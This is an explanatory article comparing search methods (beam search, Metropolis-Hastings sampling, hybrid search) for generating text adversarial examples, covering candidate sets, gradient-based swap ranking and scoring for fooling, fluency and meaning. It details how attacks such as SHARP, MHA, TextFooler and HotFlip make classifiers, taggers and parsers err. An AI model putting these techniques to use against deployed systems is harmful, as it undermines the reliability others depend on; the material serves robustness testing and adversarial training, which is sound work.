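# Beam search, Metropolis-Hastings sampling and hybrid search for generating text adversarial examples

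## What a text adversarial example is, and why finding one is a search problem

A text adversarial example is a lightly edited sentence on which a language model gives a wrong answer, although a person still reads it as normal text. *SHARP* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared three of the many methods for finding such sentences: beam search, Metropolis-Hastings sampling and a hybrid of the two. One of its examples starts from "But stocks kept falling.", which a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, analysed correctly. The search replaced "But" with "And" and "kept" with "are", and inserted "then". The parser analysed the result, "And then stocks are falling.", incorrectly, although it is no harder for a person to read.

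People look for adversarial examples to test models and to retrain them. Accuracy on a fixed test set is an average, so it doesn't show which inputs a model fails on. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that the parser handled "It is widely expected that they will." correctly but failed when the full stop was removed, a change few testers would think to try.

Retraining, usually called adversarial training, means adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data and training the model again. This can make the model more resistant to attack but less accurate on unedited sentences. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It was right on 77.30% of unedited sentences, but on only 2.23% after an attack called TextFooler had edited them. Retraining on TextFooler's output raised the second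 figure to 29.63% but lowered the first to 61.85%. The quality of the added sentences probably matters too. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) argue that a model can fit garbled sentences without much change in how it treats real ones.

### Definitions

An attacker can change an image's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Text has no equivalent, because two different strings of words are never indistinguishable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines a successful example using a goal function and a set of constraints. Let F be the model, x a sentence that it answers correctly, and x_adv the edited sentence. The goal function G(F, x_adv) is true if the model's answer to x_adv is wrong in the way the attacker wants. Each constraint, C_1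 to C_n, compares x_adv with x and is either true or false. The edited sentence is a successful adversarial example only if G and every constraint are true.

Their constraints come in four kinds, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. The third kind limits how many characters may change. The fourth requires that a reader not suspect tampering, which "Am I gonna compare thee" would fail. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct answer too, but not always. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the answer.

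The victim model is the trained model under attack. Running it once on one candidate sentence is a query, and researchers usually measure an attack's running time in queries, since these take up most of it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the victim model's outputs. A white-box attack also uses its internals, including its weights and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. Zhang, Jia and colleagues work in the black-box setting. The attack success rate is the share of attacked sentences for which an adversarial example is found.

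### The tasks

Most of the experiments concern four tasks. The simplest is sentiment classification, in which the model labels a text, often a review, as positive or negative. One such classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

In textual entailment, the model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). One example pairs the premise "a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth" with the hypothesis "a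 male has a device near his mouth". The victim model correctly chose entailment. An older attack, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used as their baseline, changed "a male" to "a masculine", and the model's answer became neutral. The new hypothesis is bad English, but it still follows from the premise.

Part-of-speech tagging assigns every word a grammatical label, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. One of the edited sentences in *SHARP* is "Buyers had stepped in to open futures market." The tagger labeled "open" as a verb and "in" as part of the phrasal verb "step in", but the listed correct answers are adjective and preposition. The tagger's reading, that buyers stepped in so as to open a market, is arguably better. It is often unclear what the correct answer for an edited sentence is.

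Dependency parsing, the task in the "stocks" example, links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", the head of "morning" is "flight" and the head of "flight" is "prefer". Every word has exactly one head, except the main word of the sentence, which is attached to an artificial root. The links form a tree.

The standard measure of a parser is the unlabeled attachment score, the percentage of words to which it gives the right head. "Unlabeled" means that the score ignores the type of link, such as subject or object. In *Dependency Parsing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of an imaginary parser that analyzes "Book me the flight through Houston". It gives "me" the wrong head, and "flight" the right head but the wrong type of link. Five of the six heads are correct, so the unlabeled score is 5/6, while the stricter score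 that also checks the type of link is 4/6. The parser that failed on "And then stocks are falling." was not a weak one, since it had an unlabeled attachment score of 95.37 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with their grammatical analyses.

Tagging and parsing are both structured prediction tasks, meaning that each answer has many linked parts. Because an answer can be partly wrong, Zhang, Jia and colleagues report two success rates. The sentence-level rate is the share of edited sentences with at least one mistake. The token-level rate is the share of tokens (words and punctuation marks) in the edited sentences that have the wrong head or the wrong tag. By the listed answers, the sentence about the futures market has two wrong tags among nine tokens, so it counts as a full success at sentence level and as 22% at token level. Neither rate would be zero without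 the edits, since a parser or tagger also makes mistakes on unedited sentences.

### Perplexity

An attack that tries thousands of candidates cannot have a person judge whether each one reads naturally. The usual substitute is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a sentence is to a language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it as the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, with the Nth root taken, where N is the number of words:

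perplexity = (1 / P(sentence))^(1/N)

Suppose a sentence has four words, and a language model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, each given the words before it. The product is 0.0001, its inverse is 10,000, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10, which is the sentence's perplexity. This means the sentence is as hard to predict, on average, as one in which each word is chosen from ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is taken as a sign of greater fluency.

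The root makes sentences of different lengths comparable, but it also means that a single unlikely word has less effect in a longer sentence. Replacing the third word of the four-word sentence with one that is a hundred times less likely, with the other probabilities unchanged, raises the perplexity from 10 to about 32. In a twenty-word sentence, the same replacement raises perplexity by only about 26%, which may well be acceptable in an attack.

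Perplexity also depends on the language model used to compute it. Jurafsky and Martin report that, on a 1.5-million-word sample of the *Wall Street Journal*, perplexity is 962 for a model that uses only the frequency of each word, 170 for one that also uses the previous word, and 109 for one that uses the previous two. Perplexities from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same model.

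### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris et al.) divides every attack into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search algorithm. The goal function and constraints are the conditions in the definition above. The transformation generates edited versions of a sentence, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym or misspelling it. The search algorithm selects which versions to try on the victim model and which to edit further.

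In TextFooler, the goal is any wrong label. The constraints require the new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and the whole sentence to stay similar to the original by an automatic measure. The transformation replaces a word with one that has a similar meaning. The search ranks the words by how much the victim model's output changes when each is removed, then goes down the ranking, using the most damaging substitute at each position until the label changes.

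The transformation and the constraints together define the search space, which is the set of all edited sentences that the attack may use. The success rate depends heavily on the size of this space, so comparing attacks with different search spaces has misled people about their search algorithms. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, a method that breeds new candidates from the most successful old ones. But TextFooler also had looser constraints. It accepted replacement words with a similarity to the original as low as 0.5, while the earlier attack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often. They also tightened TextFooler's constraints to match what human judges accepted as the same meaning, and added a grammar checker. With the search process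 unchanged, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

### Why trying every sentence fails

The simplest search algorithm would try every possible edited sentence. Suppose an attack may only replace words, and each of the W words in a sentence has T possible substitutes. Each position then has T + 1 options, since the original word may also stay, so there are (T + 1)^W possible sentences. One of these is the original, which leaves (T + 1)^W − 1 edited sentences, the count given in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020).

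A sentence of ten words with five substitutes each has 6^10 − 1 = 60,466,175 altered versions. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take nearly 17 hours. A twenty-word sentence has about 3.7 million billion, which would take more than 100,000 years at the same rate. Stricter constraints lower T, but the total still grows exponentially with W. The formula also leaves out insertions and deletions, which *SHARP* allows. If an attack may insert words, the sentence can keep growing, so the search space has no natural limit.

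Most of those 60 million sentences differ from the original in many words, but an attacker prefers to change only a few. Only 50 of them differ in one word, 1,125 in two and 15,000 in three, so trying all the one-word edits takes little compute. But one edit is often not enough, and the best first edit may not be part of the best combination. A search that always takes the best next edit can therefore end at a local optimum, a sentence that no single edit improves even though a better one exists several edits away. Words are also discrete, with nothing halfway between "kept" and "are", so the search cannot move gradually from one sentence to another.

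Practical attacks therefore explore a small part of the search space, with no guarantee of finding the best sentence. They need a score that rises as a candidate gets closer to what the attacker wants. In *SHARP*, all three strategies try to raise a score that combines how well a sentence fools the victim model, how fluent it is and how close it stays to the original meaning. Beam search edits a handful of sentences at each step and keeps the few results with the highest scores. Metropolis-Hastings sampling proposes one random edit at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends largely on the scores, so it sometimes moves to a lower-scoring sentence and can escape a local optimum. Hybrid search randomly chooses between the two methods at each step, mostly sampling at the start and mostly beam search towards the end. In tests by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, it caused slightly more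 errors than beam search alone and far more than sampling alone.

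## Turning a whole vocabulary into a few possible edits

Beam search, Metropolis-Hastings sampling and the hybrid of the two all build an adversarial example one edit at a time, and most edits need a new word. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words, nearly all of which would ruin the sentence at any given position. Attackers therefore reduce the vocabulary to a candidate set, a short list of words to try at that position. No search can find an adversarial example that depends on a word missing from this list.

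### Why the method for images fails on text

Attackers of image models need no such list. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, which direction of change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one small step in that direction. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, write it as

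x* = x + ε · sgn(∇x c(f, x, y))

where x is the image, f the model, c its loss and y the correct answer. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same small amount ε. The result is still an image, since a pixel can take a slightly different value.

Words are discrete, but a neural model converts each one into a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, and words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. As *PerturbScore* (2023) points out, an attacker can add noise to the vector but not to the text. The film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked had a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with a vector of 128 coordinates, so only 10,000 points in that 128-dimensional space are words. A small change to the vector for "good" gives a point between them, which no text the attacker could type would produce.

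Rounding to the nearest word doesn't make the method work. If the step is shorter than half the distance to the closest other word, the nearest word is still "good" and the sentence hasn't changed. A longer step can change the word, but the new word may lie in a rather different direction from the step. One early attack rounded every word in the sentence this way, and *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes its output as word salad.

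Papernot and colleagues instead searched the dictionary for the word whose offset from the current one best matched the signs of the gradient. By changing about 9 words in an average review of 71, they made the classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews. Their rule has no condition on grammar or meaning, so the new word can be absurd. *SemAttack* (2022) keeps the gradient step but rounds only to words from a candidate set, chosen in advance for their closeness in meaning.

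### Using the gradient to rank swaps

The gradient can also help to choose among real words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use it to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the loss, without making the swap. They began with single characters. Their method represents each character as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, where the entry for the letter present is 1 and all others are 0. Swapping letter a for letter b lowers a's entry by 1 and raises b's by 1. Over a short step, a function changes by roughly its slope times the length of the step, so the estimated change in the loss J is

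ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

where each term is the slope of the loss with respect to that letter's entry. If the slope is 0.7 for b and 0.2 for a, the estimated rise is 0.5. The attacker computes this for every letter at every position and picks the largest value.

For words, the list has one entry per word in the vocabulary. Since the model uses this list only to look up a word vector, the same estimate can be written with the vectors e_a and e_b of the old and new words:

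ΔJ ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇e J

The dot means multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The estimate is therefore large when the new word's vector is far from the old one in a direction that increases the loss.

Trying every swap in a twenty-word sentence with a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 600,000 queries. The estimate takes only one query and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes at once.

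It worked very well on characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about Soweto moved a classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". With beam search, the attack made the classifier at least 90% confident of a wrong answer on more than 90% of the stories. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the edited ones.

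Whole words were harder, since a single swap can reverse the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the vectors of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The new word also had to be the same part of speech, and very common words such as "the" could not be replaced. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, for 2% of the sentences that the victim model had classified correctly. In one, a reviewer says that "enigma" is a good name for a film so obtuse, and changing "good" to "terrific" makes the model misclassify the review.

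The estimate can be badly wrong because it treats the loss as a straight line. Suppose a word vector had only one coordinate, z, the current word were at z = 0, and moving to z changed the loss by z − z². The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated change is z. For a word at 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 and the true change is 0.09. For a word at 2, the estimate is 2 but the true change is −2. The ranking would put the second word far ahead, although it makes the victim model more likely to answer correctly. On an image, the attacker can shrink ε until the straight line is accurate enough, but a word swap has to move the full distance to the new word. Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each swap, which stops errors from one swap carrying over to the next estimate but doesn't shorten the next move.

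A safer use of the gradient is to let it pick a shortlist and then run the victim model on the words that remain. MHA, the attack by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues that uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, does this. Its black-box version scores a word w for position m by how well it fits the sentence:

S_B(w) = LM(w | words before m) × LM_b(w | words after m)

LM is a language model that reads forwards and LM_b one that reads backwards. The white-box version multiplies this score by a cosine:

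S_W(w) = S_B(w) × cos(∇e L, e_m − e)

Here e_m is the vector of the current word and e is the vector of the new one. L is the loss measured against the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker wants this loss to fall, so the formula subtracts the new vector from the old one to favour moves against the gradient. A word that would move the model away from the attacker's chosen answer gets a negative score and ranks below every word with a positive score, however well it reads. The cosine measures only direction, so, unlike the HotFlip estimate, it doesn't reward a word for being far away. It doesn't penalise distance either, and the straight-line problem remains.

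The 30 words with the highest scores form the candidate set, and MHA runs the victim model on each. With at most 200 proposals per sentence, that comes to 6,000 queries, which is also the limit that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues set in their tests. Without the shortlist, each proposal would need a query for every word in the vocabulary. (The shortlist also enters the rule by which a sampler accepts or rejects a proposal.)

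Adding the gradient reduced the average number of queries from 1,372 to 748 on film reviews and from 682 to 525 on textual entailment, and the success rate rose slightly on both. Some of the difference may arise because the white-box version can only replace words, while the black-box version also inserts and deletes them. Using the gradient may also have made the sentences less fluent. Volunteers ranked sentences from three attacks, with 1 as the most fluent, and gave the white-box version an average of 2.03 and the black-box version 1.80, but this is weak evidence because they saw only 20 examples.

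MHA drops insertion and deletion in white-box mode because the cosine requires both an old word vector and a new one. An inserted word has no old vector, and a deleted word has no new one. The attacker could insert a random word and compute the gradient there, but that would be the gradient for a sentence that already contains the random word. The change from the original sentence to that one is discrete, so it has no gradient. HotFlip avoids the problem for characters by treating an insertion as a series of swaps, in which each later letter of the word moves one place to the right, and adding up the estimates. Applied to words, this would mean swapping every later word in the sentence for its neighbour, and each of those large changes would add error.

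All of this requires the victim model's gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the gradient from queries alone by swapping in a sample of similar words and combining the resulting changes into a direction. Under strict constraints on edits, this was hardly better than a plain search.

### Synonym lists and word vectors

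Black-box attackers often begin with words that mean roughly the same as the original. Yoo and colleagues used three sources of such words. WordNet is a database of English words that records synonyms, among other relations. HowNet is a Chinese and English database that breaks meanings down into basic units called sememes, and attackers treat words with matching units as substitutes. The third source is a set of word vectors, in which a word's nearest neighbours serve as its substitutes. Ordinary word vectors may offer antonyms as substitutes, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. Yoo and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors, which separate synonyms from antonyms better.

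A word has fewer substitutes when the similarity threshold is higher. Berger and colleagues counted neighbours in the counter-fitted set, which covers 65,713 words and word pieces. At a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the threshold Yoo and colleagues had used, entries have 0.72 neighbours on average. Entries with at least one neighbour average 2.63, so only about 27% of entries have any. A ten-word sentence might then have three words that can change, with about three substitutes each, which gives 4^3 − 1 = 63 edited sentences. With five substitutes for every word, it would have about 60 million. An attacker could try all 63, and Berger and colleagues found that picking permitted words at random did nearly as well as searching.

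A high threshold protects the meaning fairly well, but a word can have several senses, and a list of synonyms doesn't show which one applies. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) separates substitutes that match the sense of the original word in its sentence from those that match some other sense. *BeamAttack*, by Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023), includes an example of the second kind. PWWS, an attack that uses a synonym list, changed "an enormous feeling of empathy for its characters" in a review to "an enormous smell of empathy for its eccentric". "Eccentric" is a synonym of "character" in the sense of an odd person, but the review uses "characters" in a different sense.

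Substitutions can also introduce grammatical errors because the list ignores the surrounding words, a weakness that *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) criticises in earlier attacks based on word vectors. Requiring the same part of speech removes some errors, but a coarse check still allows a singular noun where the sentence needs a plural. In two synonym attacks that Morris and colleagues examined, 38% of the edits introduced grammatical errors.

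### Hiding the word and predicting it

A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. *SHARP* uses one, RoBERTa, to build its candidate sets. To replace a word, Zhang, Jia and colleagues mask it and take the words to which RoBERTa assigns the highest probability in that position. To insert a word, they add a mask after an existing word and do the same. Deleting a word requires no candidates.

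These candidates usually fit the grammar, because the model has the whole sentence to go on. They come with no guarantee of meaning. Once the attacker hides "good" in "this was a good movie", the masked model has no information about which word stood there, and "bad" fits as well as "great". One of the edits in *SHARP* turned "What is Santa Fe worth?" into "What is Santa actually worth?". The new sentence is perfectly good English, but the question is no longer about a city. (The parser got it wrong, treating "Santa" as dependent on "actually".)

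MHA has the same weakness, since its candidates also come from language models. In the entailment example with the microphone, its black-box version changed "near his mouth" to "near his car". The victim model's answer changed from entailment to neutral, which is the correct label for the edited text. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting how far the new word's vector may be from the old word's. On film reviews they forbade edits to negations and sentiment words, which prevents changing "good" to "bad" but not "mouth" to "car".

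An attack that uses a masked model therefore needs a separate check on meaning. *SHARP* includes one in its score. Zhu and colleagues discard candidates that have a different part of speech from the original word or make the whole sentence too dissimilar to the original by an automatic measure. They also compared word vectors and a masked model as sources of candidates by attacking a film-review classifier built on BERT, a widely used masked language model that researchers adapt to other tasks. Word vectors alone succeeded on 89.0% of reviews and changed 15.3% of the words, while candidates from BERT succeeded on 93.6% and changed 13.1%. Sentences from both sources had about the same automatic similarity to the originals.

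Using the two sources together raised the success rate to 95.3% and lowered the share of changed words to 11.7%. This is probably partly because the attack takes up to 50 words from each source, so the combined list can offer twice as many options. The average number of queries also rose, from 101 to 140.

### How much the search space matters

Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search, which makes the single best swap at each step, with each of their three sources of substitutes. The victim model was BERT, adapted to three tasks. These are its success rates:

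| Task | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 39.5% | 93.2% | 63.2% |
| Film reviews | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Textual entailment | 19.8% | 87.3% | 49.6% |

On Yelp reviews, the best and worst sources differed by more than 50 points, while replacing greedy search with a beam search of width eight added two to four points within each source.

The lists alone don't account for the gap, because Yoo and colleagues applied different constraints to each. With all three, the new word had to be the same part of speech as the original. With word vectors, the new word also had to pass the 0.9 threshold, and the edited sentence had to score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. Of these two checks, HowNet had only the sentence-level one, and WordNet had a sentence-level check that used a different measure. Yoo and colleagues left out the word-level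 threshold for the two databases because some of the words in them may have no vector, and because the team assumed that words from a curated source would be similar enough. The threshold probably explains much of the low figure for word vectors. When Berger and colleagues removed every constraint and allowed the 50 nearest neighbours, greedy search on film reviews went from 20.6% to 100%.

A larger search space also requires more queries. On Yelp, greedy search averaged 810 queries per successful attack with word vectors, 1,480 with WordNet and 3,668 with HowNet. Perplexity rose by about 22% with word vectors, 23% with HowNet and 50% with WordNet, so HowNet, which had the highest success rate, damaged fluency much less than WordNet, which had the second highest. These averages cover only texts that every search algorithm successfully attacked, and those texts differ between sources. Perplexity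 also doesn't measure whether the meaning was preserved.

Lengthening the list within one source helps less and less. In *SHARP*, the share of words that the parser got wrong rose as the candidate set grew from 1 word to 10, but by less with each addition. The same happened as the number of search steps rose from 10 to 100. Since computation grows in proportion to both, Zhang, Jia and colleagues chose 5 candidates and 50 steps. Adding candidates probably helps less partly because a masked model ranks the most natural words first, so later words tend to make the sentence less fluent and lower its score.

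The number of candidates is uncertain, because the description of the method gives 50, while the discussion of settings and the appendix give 5. The smaller number is more plausible, because it is within the range that Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested and matches their experiment on beam width, which pairs a width of 2 with 5 candidates. The 50 may be a mistake for the number of steps, which is also 50. With a beam of two sentences, anyone repeating the attack for that many steps would score at most 500 edited sentences for each original with 5 candidates, and up to 5,000 with 50.

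## Scoring a sentence for fooling the model, fluency and meaning

A candidate set leaves a handful of words for each position, and the search still has to rank the sentences those words produce. It has three aims that often conflict: fooling the victim model, keeping the sentence fluent and staying close to the original meaning. Yoo and colleagues score only the first and turn the other two into rules. MHA's score covers the first two, and SHARP's covers all three.

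### Fooling as the score, with rules for the rest

For an edited sentence x′, Yoo and colleagues use

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

where y is the correct label of the original sentence and F_y(x′) is the probability that the victim model gives to that label. If a classifier is 95% sure that a review is positive and one swap lowers this to 60%, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.40. With only two labels, the model's answer changes as soon as the score passes 0.5.

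With three labels, as in textual entailment, the highest-scoring sentence may fail to fool the model even when a lower-scoring one succeeds. Suppose the correct label is entailment. One edit leaves the model at 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction, so the score is 0.60 but the answer is still right. Another edit leaves it at 0.45 for entailment, 0.50 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. This sentence fools the model but scores only 0.55. In Yoo and colleagues' published pseudocode, beam search checks only the top-scoring candidate for success at each step, so it would miss the second sentence and go on editing. How often this happens is unclear, and it probably adds queries more often than it makes the attack fail.

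This score doesn't include fluency or meaning. A candidate must pass the similarity thresholds of 0.9 and the part-of-speech check, and the attack may not change the same word twice. Yoo and colleagues measure perplexity only on the finished examples. The advantage of fixed rules is that a sentence with a similarity of 0.89 is rejected however well it fools the model. The drawback is that similarity above the threshold doesn't affect the score, so the search doesn't favor a more faithful sentence at 0.99 over one at 0.91.

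### Fluency inside the score

In MHA, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues use

π(x | ỹ) ∝ LM(x) · C(ỹ | x)

Here ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, C(ỹ | x) is the victim model's probability for that label, and LM(x) is the probability a language model gives the sentence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so only the ratio between two sentences' scores matters.

LM(x) can change by a much larger factor than C. An edit that raises the victim model's confidence in the wrong label from 5% to 95% multiplies C by 19. If the new word is a hundred times less likely than the old one and the other probabilities stay the same, LM(x) falls by a factor of 100. The new score is 0.19 times the old one, so the edited sentence ranks lower even though it now fools the model.

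LM(x) is the probability of the whole sentence, without the Nth root used in perplexity, so the penalty for one odd word doesn't shrink as the sentence gets longer.

Scoring fluency by LM(x), the probability of the sentence, also penalizes long sentences. Suppose a four-word sentence has a probability of 0.0001 and a perplexity of 10, and we insert a word that the language model gives a probability of 0.5, leaving the other probabilities unchanged. The sentence's probability halves, but its perplexity falls to about 7.2 because the new word is easier to predict than the others are on average. A score based on perplexity would therefore encourage padding, which LM(x) discourages. The bias towards short sentences may contribute to a fault that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report in MHA, which stops as soon as the label changes, sometimes with an incomplete sentence. They suggest making the attack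 finish the sentence before it stops.

The formula doesn't include the original sentence, so the score doesn't measure how far an edit has moved from it. On film reviews, the ban on editing negations and sentiment words seems to have been enough to make up for this. Three volunteers labelled 40 edited reviews from each attack, and by their labels 99.2% of those from black-box MHA and 96.7% of those from white-box MHA were real adversarial examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report no such check for entailment, where MHA could turn "near his mouth" into "near his car".

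Yoo and colleagues object to the claim that MHA beats an older genetic attack, because only the older attack had constraints meant to preserve meaning. Without them, MHA had more sentences to choose from. Yoo and colleagues left MHA out of their comparison because they could not reproduce its results.

### All three aims in one number

In SHARP, Zhang, Jia and colleagues maximise

F(x) = r(x) · s(x, x_ori) / f(x)

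where x_ori is the original sentence. The first factor, r, measures fooling. It is high when the victim model disagrees with two reference models that agree with each other. A reference model is a separate model whose output stands in for the unknown correct answer. When all three models agree on every word, r is 1, and it can't exceed 3.

The factor s is BERTScore, which compares two sentences using word vectors that depend on context. It matches each token of the edited sentence to the most similar token of the original and averages the similarities to get P, then does the same in the other direction to get R. The score is their F1 measure, 2PR / (P + R). If P is 0.90 and R is 0.94, s is 0.92. The divisor f is perplexity.

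Zhang, Jia and colleagues included s to prevent what they call "zombie" output. A score that ignores the original sentence has the same maximum whatever sentence the search starts from, so a thorough search would keep ending at the same few sentences.

Suppose a sentence has r = 1.7, s = 0.92 and f = 5.2. Its score is 1.7 × 0.92 / 5.2 = 0.30. A second sentence fools the victim model more thoroughly, with r = 2.0, and is just as close to the original, but is less fluent, with f = 8. Its score is only 2.0 × 0.92 / 8 = 0.23, and it would need an r above 2.6 to score higher than the first.

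The meaning factor has much less influence. If s in the first sentence fell from 0.92 to 0.88, a drop in f from 5.2 to just under 5.0 would make up for it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found an average s of 0.88 for sentences they edited at random. Over the range s takes in practice, a small gain in fluency therefore outweighs the difference between a careful edit and a random one.

### What scale the perplexity is on

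The values of f in this example fit the curve that Zhang, Jia and colleagues published for the score during a search, which rises from about 0.22 to about 0.30 over 50 steps. The values don't fit the perplexities in the same paper's results, which were computed with the language model GPT-2 and average 157 for SHARP's edited test sentences. With f = 157, the score could never exceed 3 / 157, or about 0.02.

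One explanation is that the search divides by the logarithm of perplexity. The natural logarithm of 157 is 5.06, so r = 1.7 and s = 0.92 give a score of 0.31, close to the top of the curve. The error rates that Zhang, Jia and colleagues report imply an average r of at most about 1.7, so the numbers agree well. The other explanation is that f comes from a masked language model such as RoBERTa. The paper's wording supports this, and a masked model would give lower perplexities because it predicts each word from the words on both sides.

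Anyone repeating the attack needs to know whether f is plain perplexity or its logarithm. An edit that doubles perplexity from 150 to 300 has to double r to keep the same score if f is plain perplexity, but has to raise r by only 14% if f is the logarithm. The printed formula points to plain perplexity, but the published curve rules out plain GPT-2 perplexity, so the place to check is the code that Zhang, Jia and colleagues released.

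### Removing one factor at a time

Zhang, Jia and colleagues also ran their hybrid search on 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank, removing each factor in turn. The table gives the results for the parser, counting errors only where both reference models agree on the answer.

| Score | Words wrong | Sentences with an error | GPT-2 perplexity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 32.8% | 95.6% | 188 | 0.92 |
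| Without meaning (s) | 33.0% | 97.7% | 220 | 0.91 |
| Without fluency (f) | 41.2% | 100% | 673 | 0.92 |
| Without fooling (r) | 3.0% | 24.4% | 67 | 0.93 |
| Random edits | 7.9% | 45.5% | 920 | 0.88 |

Dropping fluency from the score raises the share of wrong words by about a quarter and more than triples the sentences' perplexity under GPT-2. The average BERTScore doesn't change, which suggests that it is poor at detecting broken English.

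Without r, the search does worse than random editing at fooling the parser. It looks only for predictable sentences close to the original, which the parser probably handles well because they resemble its training data. The fluency factor then makes the text more predictable than what people wrote, with a perplexity of 67 against an average of 156 for the original sentences in the test set.

Removing the meaning factor barely changes the results in the table, which is expected because the factor has a narrow range. The candidate words come from a masked language model that sees the rest of the sentence, and this alone may keep BERTScore high.

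The full score also lets large changes of meaning through. In the tagging experiments, SHARP turned "Are you kidding!" into "Wait. Were you kidding?". The original expresses disbelief at something just said, while the new version asks whether an earlier remark was a joke. BERTScore was unlikely to give this pair a low score, because "you" and "kidding" appear in both sentences, "were" is a form of the same verb as "are", and an average over tokens has no special penalty for turning an exclamation into a question. The tagger got three of the six tags wrong by the listed answers.

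Such a miss matters more in sentiment classification and entailment, where the attack relies on the original label still being correct, so a change of meaning can make a "successful" example worthless. In tagging and parsing, SHARP takes the correct answer for the edited sentence from the reference models, so "Wait. Were you kidding?" is a reasonable test of a tagger even if its meaning has changed. The meaning factor mainly keeps the examples varied in these tasks.

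### Perplexity and human judgement

Both MHA and SHARP treat low perplexity as a sign that people will find a sentence fluent, though their own evaluations give some reason to doubt this. Zhang, Jia and colleagues asked three volunteers with a background in linguistics to rate parser attacks on 50 sentences, using a scale of 1 to 5. An older attack that can only replace a word with another of the same part of speech had the highest average perplexity, 282 against 157 for SHARP, but the volunteers rated it the most fluent, at 4.57 against 4.21.

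MHA's entailment results show a similar reversal. The white-box version had the lowest perplexity (332) and the genetic attack the highest (834), but the volunteers who ranked the 20 examples found the genetic attack's sentences slightly more fluent.

A likely reason is that perplexity measures more than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence s as a sum:

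P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over every message m that someone might want to convey and over g, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if they make an error. A sentence can therefore be improbable because it contains an error or because few people would want to say it. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people seldom talk about several moons.

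Hu and colleagues tested these implications on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When the two sentences in a pair were nearly the same, the difference in their probabilities correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found them. In the English tests, models gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. But when the team pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. The chance that a random grammatical sentence outranked a random ungrammatical one was at most 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. This was true even for average log-probability per token, which ranks sentences in the reverse order of perplexity.

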